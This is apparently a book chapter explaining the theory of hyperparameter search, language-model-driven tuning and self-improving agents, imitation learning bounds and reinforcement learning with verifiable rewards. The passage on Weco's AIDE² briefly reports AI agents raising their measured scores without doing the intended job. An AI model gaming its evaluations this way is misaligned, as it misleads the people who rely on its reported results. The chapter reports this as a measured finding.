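Before training a neural network, a developer has to choose its hyperparameters. These are settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. The only sure way to evaluate a combination of settings is to train a network with it. The result is noisy because training starts from random numbers and uses the data in random order.

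An automated search for the best combination of hyperparameters is a bandit problem with one arm for each possible combination, and there are usually infinitely many. The search can succeed only because a trial of one combination also gives information about similar ones. For example, a learning rate of 0.011 usually works about as well as one of 0.010. The number of trials a search needs depends on how similar two combinations must be for a trial of one to give information about the other.

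### Predicting the results of untried settings

A Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions. It treats the score f(x) of each combination of settings x as unknown, and assumes that the scores of any group of combinations follow a joint bell curve. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the scores at x and x′. If every score has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a single trial at x with noise variance σ² gives the result y, the prediction for x′ has

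mean k·y/(1 + σ²) and variance 1 − k²/(1 + σ²).

A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where r is the distance between the two combinations and ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades. Suppose we tune one setting, scaled to run from 0 to 1, with ℓ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, and a trial scores 1. At a distance of 0.1, the predicted score is 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.48. At a distance of 0.5, it is 0.04 with a standard deviation of 1.00, so the trial provides almost no information there.

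Choosing a kernel therefore means assuming how smooth the function is. The squared exponential kernel implies that it is extremely smooth. The Matérn kernels have a parameter ν that controls the smoothness. Functions drawn with ν = 0.5 are as jagged as a chart of share prices, while those drawn with ν = 2.5 curve gently.

Bayesian optimisation uses these predictions to choose each trial. The best-studied rule, GP-UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCBVI does in small worlds. It runs the combination with the highest value of

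predicted mean + √β × predicted standard deviation.

With √β = 2, the distant setting in the example has a value of 2.04 and the near one 1.83, so the rule explores by choosing the distant setting. With √β = 1, the values are 1.04 and 1.35, so the rule chooses the near setting.

Another popular rule, expected improvement, picks the trial with the largest average gain over the best score so far. When results are noisy, it matters how the learner defines that best score. *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average loss per trial shrinks to zero if the learner uses the model's best predicted score. It proves less for the best single observed score, which may be the result of luck.

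### How much the trials can reveal

The maximum information gain, written γ_T, is the most information that T trials can provide about a function drawn from the Gaussian process. It equals the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/σ²) over all choices of T trials, where K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of trials and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose σ = 1 and T = 10,000. If all the trials use the same settings, they provide ½ ln(10,001), or about 4.6 nats, of information. If they are divided equally among 100 combinations with unrelated scores, they provide about 231 nats. Up to a logarithmic factor, γ_T therefore measures how many separate options the learner effectively has. For a Matérn kernel with d settings, γ_T grows in proportion to T^(d/(2ν + d)). With ν = 2.5 and 10,000 trials, this rate gives about 14 for two settings and 460 for ten, ignoring constants.

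### A bump that could be anywhere

Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved the first lower bounds for this problem with noisy trials. Their bounds cover both simple regret, the shortfall of the final recommendation, and total regret over the search. They are minimax bounds over all functions whose norm is at most B. This norm, which comes from the kernel, measures roughness and is larger for tall or narrow bumps than for low or broad ones.

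The hard function is nearly flat except for one bump of height 2ε. The proof places the bump at one point of a grid over the space of settings, so that no combination of settings is within ε of the best for two different bump positions. Finding a combination within ε of the best is then the same as finding the bump.

The norm limits how narrow the bump can be. Under a Matérn kernel, halving its width multiplies the norm by about 2^ν, so the width can shrink only to about (ε/B)^(1/ν). This leaves about (B/ε)^(d/ν) possible positions. By the two-point method, checking one of them takes order σ²/ε² trials. Multiplying the two figures gives a minimum of order

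(σ²/ε²) × (B/ε)^(d/ν) trials,

which is (1/ε)^(2 + d/ν) when σ and B are both 1. The table shows what this means for ν = 2.5 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

| Settings | Possible positions | Trials | Time on one machine, five minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 250 | 21 hours |
| 2 | 6.3 | 630 | 2.2 days |
| 5 | 100 | 10,000 | 35 days |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 million | 9.5 years |

Improving accuracy also takes more trials when there are more settings to tune. Halving ε takes four times as many trials when comparing two systems, seven times as many when tuning two settings, and 64 times as many when tuning ten.

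A stronger smoothness assumption greatly lowers these figures. For the squared exponential kernel, Scarlett and colleagues' bound is of order (1/ε²) × (log 1/ε)^(d/2), which is about 6,500 trials for ten settings. But a learner can't easily check which kernel is right, because a narrow bump has almost no effect on any trial that misses it.

### A bound for almost any kernel

Scarlett and colleagues had to design their bumps separately for each kernel. In October 2026, Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, proved a bound for every continuous kernel that isn't constant, on any closed and bounded set of settings. On the hardest function, every algorithm has a total regret of at least order

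√(Tγ_T / log T).

Ma and Scarlett start from the spread of trials that would teach a learner the most, and use it to calculate d_T, roughly the number of independent features of the function that T trials can determine. For each combination of settings in the spread, they construct a function that peaks there at a height of σ√(d_T/T)/4. They compare a world with one of these peaks, chosen at random, to a world where the function is zero everywhere. The divergence between the records of trials in the two worlds is at most 1/32, so the learner behaves almost as if there were no peak, and its regret is at least σ√(T·d_T)/16. This is the bandit bound of order √(KT) with d_T in place of K, the number of arms. Since γ_T is larger than d_T by at most a factor of order log T, the general bound follows.

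The logarithm can't always be removed. With a fixed, finite number of options, γ_T grows with log T, but the best algorithms have regret of only order √T. Ma and Scarlett do remove the logarithm for Matérn kernels. With ν = 2.5, the regret over 10,000 trials is then about 370 units for two settings and 2,150 for ten, ignoring constants.

Ma and Scarlett report that the main bound came from exchanges they led with an AI agent, and that further exchanges made the proof much simpler. They checked every AI-assisted proof line by line.

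Several algorithms come within logarithmic factors of the bound, but the known worst-case guarantee for plain GP-UCB is larger, at about γ_T√T. For ten settings and 10,000 trials, that is 46,000 units, more than twice the most the learner could lose. The guarantee is weak because GP-UCB chooses its trials using earlier results, including their noise, so every margin of error in the proof has to be wider.

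*Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2026) solves this by splitting each result in two. The method adds a random number with the same variance as the noise to one copy of the result and subtracts it from the other. If the noise follows a bell curve, the two copies have independent errors, each with twice the original variance. The learner uses one copy to choose trials and the other to judge them, which brings the regret within logarithmic factors of the lower bound. The learner needs to know how noisy each trial is.

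### Functions drawn from the prior

The hard functions are flat apart from one hidden bump. A function drawn at random from the Gaussian process rarely looks like that. With high probability, its highest peak is rounded and stands clearly above the others. The learner can recognise this peak and concentrate its trials around it, and it has less left to learn as the region it searches shrinks.

*Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) uses this to prove that plain GP-UCB's regret is, with high probability, of order √T up to logarithmic factors. For Matérn kernels, the proof requires ν > 2 and 2ν + d ≤ ν². With ν = 2.5, the second condition allows only one setting (d = 1), and with ten settings ν has to be at least 4.3. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Takeno and Iwazaki, 2026) removes that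 condition, so ν = 2.5 is smooth enough for any fixed number of settings. It also proves the same result for Thompson sampling. These results hold for most functions drawn from the prior, but they don't extend to Bayesian regret.

For 10,000 trials, √T is 100, compared with 370 and 2,150 in the worst case. The number of settings no longer affects how fast regret grows in a long run, but ten settings are still harder to tune than two because the number affects the constants, which the theory doesn't calculate. Iwazaki warns that the guarantee can become useless if the number of settings grows even as slowly as log T.

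### Why real searches need fewer trials

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms*, compared nine ways of tuning 14 settings of a small language model. Each method had 24 hours on one processor, with five minutes per training run, and none improved meaningfully after about 300 runs. The formula in the table above gives a worst case of about 40 million runs for 14 settings.

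The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because nobody knows how far the best result was from the true optimum. Dividing the range of each of the 13 numerical settings into five parts gives 1.2 billion cells. The searches visited between 29 and 805 of them and would have missed a narrow peak in any of the others. But developers rarely need the true optimum, and several features of real tuning problems make good settings easier to find than a narrow peak.

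Often only a few settings matter much. If only two of ten settings have any effect, a learner that doesn't know which two could search all 45 pairs in turn, using about 28,000 trials instead of a million. The saving shrinks when many settings interact, for example if the best learning rate depends on the batch size, the number of layers and the length of training.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the minimum for ten settings falls from a million trials to about 10,000, because the learner still has to try all 10,000 positions but needs only about one trial at each. Repeated runs become necessary again once the remaining gains are smaller than the noise.

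A developer doesn't have to finish every run. Hyperband, a method from 2017, builds on a simple scheme that eliminates poor runs early. A search might start 81 runs, stop the worst two thirds after one hour, and let the other 27 continue to three hours. It would keep stopping two thirds of the runs and tripling the time limit until a single run reaches 81 hours. This takes 297 hours of training, compared with 6,561 for finishing all 81 runs. The scheme fails when the runs that would finish best improve slowly at first. A run with a low learning rate, for instance, may look poor after an hour but have the best result after 81.

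Trials on small networks can stand in for trials on large ones. If a small run costs a hundredth as much, the same budget pays for 100 times as many trials. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a search by autoresearch, a program in which a language model edits training code and keeps the changes that help. Of roughly 700 attempts, the program kept 20 changes, which together reduced the time needed to match the older model GPT-2 by 11%. The gains held on a network twice as deep, but the difference in size between a test network and a leading commercial model is much larger. The best learning rate often falls as networks get wider, so the best settings for a small network can be wrong for a large one.

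Finally, tuning can reuse results from earlier tasks, often as good default settings. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) finds that such defaults explain nearly all the apparent advantage of using a language model to tune other models on tabular data. The language model's own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points on the data used for tuning and no measurable gain on new data. A classical search starting from the same defaults caught up with the language model within a few trials and then overtook it. When a new task differs too much from the earlier ones, the defaults can start the search in a poor region.

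Real problems can also be rougher than the kernels assume. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, a network slightly too large for the available memory crashed instead of scoring slightly worse. Random search lost 56% of its runs this way. Each crash took less than 30 seconds, so the crashes used little of the budget.

### Searches run by language models

Ferreira and colleagues compared language models with classical methods on autoresearch's training task. None of the classical methods used a Gaussian process. One of these, TPE, models how the settings of good runs differ from those of bad ones. Another, CMA-ES, draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and gradually moves and reshapes it towards good results. Their own hybrid, Centaur, shows the distribution's position and shape to a language model, which can replace the proposed settings on 30% of trials.

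The table gives averages over three repeats. The score measures how badly the trained network predicts text, so lower is better. The default settings scored about 0.991.

| Search method | Runs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing the 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 289 | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 568 | 0.9873 |
| CMA-ES | 336 | 0.9785 |
| Language model editing the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 302 | 0.9770 |
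| TPE | 317 | 0.9768 |
| Centaur (Claude Opus 4.6) | 340 | 0.9739 |

With only three repeats, the gap between TPE and the code-editing model is far too small to show that either is better. Centaur's lead over TPE is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The language model seems to have contributed knowledge that would be slow to learn from scores alone. In one successful trial, it replaced a batch size of 61 with 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to a kind of attention that needs less memory. Giving it more control made the results worse. When a mid-sized model handled 80% of the trials, the hybrid did worse than CMA-ES alone.

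*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), an analysis of 10,000 experiments run by language-model agents, argues that agents offer little beyond classical tools when they only adjust numbers within a fixed design. An agent that edits code can also change the design. The kernel bounds don't give a number of trials for this kind of search, because program code has no agreed number of dimensions or measure of smoothness.

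The company Weco applied the idea to the search program itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which one agent rewrites the code of another agent that does machine-learning research. Each trial runs the rewritten agent on a set of research tasks with a fixed budget and grades its solutions on hidden data. The system adopts a rewrite if its grade is the highest so far.

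In an eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and adopted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two more runs, the system adopted two and four rewrites. Choosing the highest of many noisy grades tends to overstate progress, so the results on other tasks are better evidence. On four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent. An earlier version did even better on two of them. On a separate set of tasks, the share of cases in which the agent raised its measured score without doing the intended job fell from 55% to 32%.

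Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an agent found this way is better at improving other agents. It produced further improvements when it took over the rewriting, but they could not tell whether it did so better than the engineers' agent. Each trial in that comparison is a complete search, with noise from both levels. If each search took eight days, running 30 in a row would take eight months.

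## Learning from human demonstrations

A learner can avoid much of this trial and error by copying an expert. Engineers have trained self-driving cars, robot arms and game-playing programs this way, and language models learn to write by predicting human text. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats copying as learning from labelled examples. The expert performs the task, and the learner fits a rule that predicts the expert's action from the current state, then uses that rule to act alone. The learner never sees a reward, but researchers judge it by how much less reward it earns than the expert.

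### How small errors compound

The training examples come only from states the expert reached. Once the learner acts alone, its own actions determine which states come next. If a self-driving car trained on recordings of a careful driver drifts onto the hard shoulder, those recordings may not show how to get back.

Suppose that on the expert's path the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in the worst case the learner earns nothing from its first mistake onwards. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is at most εt, so over an episode of H steps its expected loss is at most

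ε × (1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, established this growth of order εH², now known as compounding error.

With H = 100 steps and a mistake rate of ε = 0.01, a learner loses an average of εH, or one unit of reward out of 100, if each mistake loses only that step's reward. The average loss rises to about 37 units if mistakes are independent and the first one ends the rewards. To reduce that loss to one unit, the learner would have to make a mistake only about once in 5,000 steps.

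### How many demonstrations a copier needs

This calculation doesn't show that every learner must suffer from compounding. In the example that Ross and Bagnell used to show that εH² can occur, behaviour cloning copies the expert perfectly after a single demonstration. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point this out and prove a bound for all learners. With S states and N demonstrations, any learner's expected loss in the worst case is at least of order

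SH²/N,

up to a maximum of order H. Behaviour cloning matches this bound when the expert always takes the same action in the same state at the same step.

In the hard world, the state at each step is drawn at random. One state is common and the others are rare, each with probability 1/(N + 1). The expert's action earns a reward and leads to another random state, while any other action leads to a dead end with no reward. The right action can differ from step to step, so seeing a state at step 3 doesn't help at step 4. As in the shattered-set proof, many of the rare cases don't appear in the data, so at each step the learner meets an unfamiliar state with probability of order S/N and has to guess. Replacing ε with S/N in the earlier formula gives SH²/N.

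For the earlier world with 1,000 states, ten actions and a horizon of 100, getting within one unit of the expert takes about ten million demonstrations, ignoring constants, compared with ten billion episodes for online exploration. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) make this comparison in general terms and conclude that a good teacher is much more valuable than rewards for individual steps. However, imitation only gets the learner close to the expert, who may perform far worse than the near-optimal policy found by exploration.

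### Asking the expert and knowing the dynamics

One remedy is to let the learner practise and have the expert correct it. In DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, the learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations and then acts. For each state the learner reached, the expert gives the action it should have taken. The learner adds these labels to its data, retrains and practises again, so its data comes to include the situations its own mistakes produce. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, found that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

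DAgger doesn't improve the worst case. In the hard world, a learner that departs from the expert's advice reaches the dead end, where the expert can't teach it anything useful. Its best option is to follow the expert at every step, which yields the same data as watching a demonstration.

Practice helps when mistakes are recoverable. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies worlds in which a wrong action loses at most μ units if the expert takes over afterwards. If the learner has an error rate of ε on the states it reaches itself, its total loss over H steps is at most μεH. With H = 100, ε = 0.01 and μ = 5, that is five units. A learner with only demonstrations doesn't get this guarantee, because it may never have seen the action needed to recover from a mistake.

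A learner can also work out how to recover if it knows the dynamics, meaning the probability of every transition. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for this case splits the demonstrations in half. It copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. In the remaining states, it uses the second half to estimate where the expert goes and chooses actions that should lead to the same places. Its loss is at most of order SH^(3/2)/N, and Rajaraman and colleagues later proved that no algorithm can improve on the exponent 3/2 when there are at least three states. Knowing the dynamics can't remove the loss entirely, because a learner that knows where each action leads still doesn't know where the expert would want to go.

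The table gives the amount of data needed to get within one unit in the example, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| What the learner has | Order of the loss | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | SH²/N | 10 million demonstrations |
| Expert to question, worst case | SH²/N | 10 million practice episodes |
| Expert to question, mistakes lose at most 5 units | μSH/N | 500,000 practice episodes |
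| Demonstrations and known dynamics | SH^(3/2)/N | 1 million demonstrations |
| Rewards only, no expert | √(H³SA/N) | 10 billion episodes |

### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that the horizon penalty can vanish, a result that Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) discuss in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. To achieve this, the learner has to minimise the logarithmic loss, which is −ln of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the sum of these losses scores the demonstration as a whole instead of counting separate mistakes.

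A simple case shows why the horizon can drop out. Suppose the expert follows one of M candidate policies, none of which uses randomness. Minimising the logarithmic loss then means choosing a candidate that fits every demonstration perfectly. A candidate that departs from the expert in more than a share p of episodes fits all N demonstrations with probability at most e^(−pN). With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that survives therefore departs from the expert in at most

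ln(M/δ)/N

of episodes. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, that is 1.7% of episodes, whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000. The learner loses at most this share of the largest total reward that an episode can give.

This bound does not depend on the horizon H if two conditions hold. The total reward must not grow with H, as when a robot earns one unit for finishing the job. The number of candidates must also not grow too fast with H, and it doesn't if the learner applies the same rule at every step. Neither condition holds in the world with the SH²/N bound, where an episode can be worth H units and a policy needs a separate choice for each state at each step. With A actions there are A^(SH) policies, so ln M is SH × ln A. Multiplying by H and dividing by N gives SH²/N again, apart from the factor of ln A.

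The result is also consistent with Ross and Bagnell's formula. If a learner makes one mistake in 1.7% of its 100-step episodes, ε is 0.017% and εH² is 1.7 units out of 100. Longer demonstrations contain more labels, so ε can fall as H rises.

### Continuous actions

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that copying an expert can be exponentially harder when actions can take any value in a range, like a steering angle or the force of a robot's grip, than when they come from a finite list, like words or chess moves. Their theorem covers a learner that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on the state. On some tasks with H steps, the learner's loss when acting alone is at least of order 1.05^H times the error it could achieve on the expert's states, until the loss reaches a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps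 and two million for 300.

This happens even though the expert is smooth and uses no randomness, and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. The proof is a version of the two-point method with two possible systems, each with two coordinates that settle to zero if nobody acts on them. The demonstrations look the same in both. After the first step the expert keeps the first coordinate at exactly zero, so the learner never sees how the expert would correct a deviation in it. But an imperfect copy of the expert's first action leaves a small deviation in that coordinate.

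The learner also has to copy how the expert handles the second coordinate, and in one of the systems this breaks the link that kept the first coordinate stable. In one version of the construction, each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.125 in the first system and by −0.969 in the second. If the learner responds by adding *a* times the deviation, the multipliers become 1.125 + *a* and −0.969 + *a*. The deviation shrinks in the first system only if *a* is between −2.125 and −0.125, and in the second only if *a* is between −0.031 and 1.969, so no value works for both. Even the best compromise makes the deviation grow by 4.7% per step, or almost 100-fold over 100 steps.

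The learner would avoid the problem if it knew which system it was in, or if the demonstrations covered enough of the surrounding states. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning works in the second case. But if the system is unstable without the expert, the factor can be as large as 2^H for every learner that has only the expert's demonstrations, however complicated its policy, so an error of a millionth can become a large one in about 20 steps.

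In their experiments on a stable system of this kind, the learner's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but its error when acting alone rose. A developer who measured only the first error would have thought the learner was improving. Random actions did better than any trained policy, because the system kept correcting for them.

The two results are compatible because the first relies on exact matches. A language model can choose the same word as the expert, but a learned steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which the learner's average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, while the share of its actions that differ from the expert's stays at 100%. In that case, a bound on how often the learner departs from the expert guarantees nothing. Rounding the actions to a finite list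 doesn't solve the problem, since the rounding errors can grow exponentially.

### Acting in chunks and adding noise

Many robots already use two techniques that avoid this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why these techniques work and what they require.

In action chunking, the learner looks at the state, predicts several actions and carries them all out before looking again. This gives it fewer chances to react wrongly. Suppose deviations in a stable system shrink by 10% per step when the learner leaves them alone, but its reaction to each new look can enlarge them up to fivefold. With chunks of 16 steps, deviations shrink to 19% of their size before the next look, so even the worst reaction leaves them slightly smaller than they were at the previous look. If a reaction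 could enlarge them fiftyfold, chunks of 38 steps would be enough, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of this factor.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the system is stable and the chunks are long enough, the squared deviation from the expert's path, summed over the episode, is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations. The constant doesn't depend on H. The theorem assumes that the learned policy would be stable in some model of the system, though this model needn't be accurate.

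In one experiment, learners used chunks of one to 16 actions on a hard system like the one above, with 100 demonstrations of 64 steps each. Every learner fitted the demonstrations almost perfectly, with a training error of at most 10⁻⁶. When the learners acted alone, errors grew exponentially for those that observed the system at every step, and longer chunks reduced this growth. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. Predicting a long chunk but carrying out only its first action helped much less. Very long chunks also did worse, since carrying out 32 actions at 20 per second leaves the robot without new observations for about a second and a half.

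Chunking suits the robot arm because a fast low-level controller keeps the arm close to each commanded position. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such controller, and chunking made it perform much worse.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the demonstrations instead. While the expert acts, the equipment adds random noise to each command before carrying it out, but records the command that the expert intended. The noise pushes the system off course, so the recordings show how the expert recovers. If half the demonstrations have noise and half don't, the squared deviation is at most of order H/σ² times the squared error on this data, where σ is the size of the noise. The bound therefore grows linearly with H rather than exponentially, provided σ stays below a limit that depends on how smooth the system and the policies are.

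The noiseless half matters because noise can keep the expert away from the states it normally visits. If the expert always returns to a single point, noisy demonstrations in many dimensions almost never come close to it, so the learner may get that state wrong.

On HalfCheetah, with 300-step episodes, adding noise to the demonstrator's commands brought behaviour cloning roughly level with DAgger. DAgger collected its data in five rounds and retrained after each, while the noisy demonstrations needed only one round. The largest noise level changed each command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The learner still improved when trained on the intended commands, but failed badly when trained on the noisy ones. Noise of this size isn't always acceptable, since a human driver can't safely demonstrate recoveries on a busy road.

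### The demonstrator ceiling

A learner that copies an expert perfectly performs only as well as the expert. Without a reward or a test, it can't tell whether departing from the demonstrations would be an improvement or a mistake.

Demonstrations alone can't guarantee any gain over the expert. Two worlds can have opposite rewards, so that an action with reward r between 0 and 1 in one has reward 1 − r in the other. The same expert can give the same demonstrations in both, so the divergence between the distributions of demonstrations is zero, and a learner can't distinguish the worlds however many demonstrations it sees. Any policy that earns five units more than the expert in one world earns five units less in the other.

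The expert must be doing badly in one of these worlds, and a learner may reasonably assume that its teacher is competent. If it assumes that the expert is perfect, however, it cannot improve on the expert. It can improve if it assumes that the expert is usually right but makes random slips. For example, a robot that averages many recordings of a surgeon's movements could have a steadier hand than the surgeon.

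Averaging works even better with many teachers, but it removes only the errors that differ between them and reinforces the ones they share. Suppose 101 people independently answer a yes-or-no question. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because of a common misconception, the majority is right only 2% of the time.

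### Language models trained on human text

A language model trained to predict human text is a behaviour cloner. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and its training minimises the logarithmic loss. The exponential lower bounds for continuous actions don't apply to it, because tokens come from a finite list, the same network chooses all of them, and each choice has a known effect, which is to add the token to the text.

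Errors can still accumulate over a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing a mistake that the model never corrects, 63% of 1,000-token answers will contain at least one. A model may learn little about correcting such mistakes from published text, because it mostly leaves out the author's false starts.

The model copies a whole population of writers, so its ceiling depends on how it chooses an answer. If 60% of writers answer a question correctly and 40% repeat a myth, the training loss is lowest when the model gives the two answers those same probabilities. A model that samples from these probabilities is right 60% of the time, the same as a writer picked at random. A model that always gives the most likely answer is right every time on this question, but wrong every time on a question where most writers repeat a myth.

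A model can also combine what different people know. If one writer understands a disease and another a statistical method, a model that has learned from both may analyse a clinical trial better than either writer could alone. But to learn that a new proof or program is better than anything in its training text, the model needs information that the text doesn't contain, such as the output of a proof checker or the measured speed of the program. Developers provide this information by training models on rewards after imitation. Imitation still matters because a model can't learn from a reward for correct answers until it sometimes answers correctly.

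## Training a language model when correct answers are rare

After a language model has learned by imitation, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a checker marks each one right or wrong, for example by comparing a numerical answer with the known solution or running a program on test cases. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

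If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it needs a million attempts on average to produce its first right answer. The chance that it still has no right answer is 37% after a million attempts and 5% after three million. At 5,000 tokens per answer, a million attempts at one problem use five billion tokens.

A model learns almost nothing from a problem until it produces a right answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens with GRPO, a widely used algorithm. GRPO generates a group of answers, often eight, and scores each one by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. If all eight are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, so every score is zero and the problem has no effect on the update. If one answer in a million is right, only about one group in 125,000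 contains a right answer. Some algorithms instead penalise every answer in an all-wrong group, which pushes the model towards answers it hasn't tried but gives it no information about which of them is right.

### One bit per answer

A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information on average, however long the answer is, and it carries a full bit only if both marks are equally likely. With a success rate of p, the average is p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits.

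| Success rate | Bits per mark | Average attempts until the first right answer | Groups of eight with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | 1 million | 0.0008% |

In the last row, a million marks together carry about 21 bits. A single correct solution from a teacher supplies about 20 bits, because the model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing it.

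Problems that the model almost always solves are equally uninformative. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that, for the same number of generated answers, training on problems of medium difficulty gave the best average results on five mathematics benchmarks. Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves avoided both extremes, because every game gave them a win and a loss to learn from.

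### Coverage and the number of samples

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn the arithmetic into a theorem. They compare the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, with the best model that training could produce. If these give answer y to problem x with probabilities π₀(y|x) and π*(y|x), the coverage coefficient is

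C = max over x and y of π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x).

A large C means that the base model rarely gives some answer that the best model gives much more often. The best model is the one with the highest average reward after subtracting β times its KL divergence from the base model, a common penalty that limits how much training changes the model. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best model's odds of giving a right answer are exp(1/β) times the base model's. With β = 0.05, that factor is 485 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of a right answer rises to 99.8%, and C is about a million. C is therefore roughly the number of answers the base model has to generate before a good one appears.

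In the theorem, the learner has no list of possible answers and can only request samples, each of which comes with d numerical features. The learner can sample from the base model or from any version of it that makes answers more likely when their features point in a chosen direction, which resembles training only the last layer of a network. Foster and colleagues count reward queries, which are the marks the learner requests, separately from sampling queries, which are the answers it generates. Since generating an answer takes time, the number of sampling queries also sets a minimum running time.

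They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm must either request marks for at least an eighth of all possible answers or generate at least order

min(C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2)) answers.

The first option is infeasible for text because there are far too many possible answers. With β = 0.02 and 125,000 features, both exponentials are about 72 billion. If C is a million, it is much smaller than either exponential, so the learner has to generate on the order of a million answers.

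The proof uses a single problem with one hidden answer that earns a high reward. The base model rarely produces this answer, and the learner doesn't know the direction in which the answer's features point. The learner can tilt the model towards any direction, but this makes the hidden answer likely only if the direction is almost exactly right. As in the hard problems for large worlds, there are exponentially many directions to try. Otherwise, the learner must draw about C answers from the base model to find the hidden one.

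### Saving marks but not samples

This lower bound is on the computation a learner needs, whereas most lower bounds on learning are on the data. The learner can need far fewer than C marks, because rewards in this setting are a weighted sum of the features, up to a constant for each problem, so marks on a few varied answers let it predict the marks of the others. Foster and colleagues cite an algorithm, XPO, that gets within ε of the best model using order d²/ε² marks whatever the coverage, but nobody knows how to run it in a reasonable time.

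The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few marks and runs in time polynomial in C. It generates many pairs of answers from the base model, but requests marks for a pair only if the two answers' features differ in a direction that the marked answers don't yet cover. The learner soon runs out of new directions, so the number of marks stays limited however many answers it generates. It then estimates the weights and draws further answers from the base model, favoring those with a high predicted reward and updating its estimate as new marks come in. A simpler algorithm that requests a mark for every answer it generates can need about C marks.

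How much this saves depends on what each mark costs. Suppose C is a million and each answer costs one cent to generate, for a total of $10,000. If each mark requires a $1,000 laboratory test, cutting the marks from a million to a thousand reduces the cost of testing from $1 billion to $1 million. If a short program marks the answers almost for free, better exploration saves little, and generating the answers still costs $10,000.

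A better training objective alone can't achieve the same saving. Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about hard computational problems, that no algorithm that explores only by sampling from models in the family can run efficiently with few marks. SpannerSampling avoids this limit by filtering the base model's answers.

### Whether training adds abilities

If training can only reinforce answers that the model already produces, it may make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. A model that solves a problem with probability p solves it within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For large k, pass@k therefore measures how many problems the model can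 solve at all, including those it solves too unreliably to do well on pass@1.

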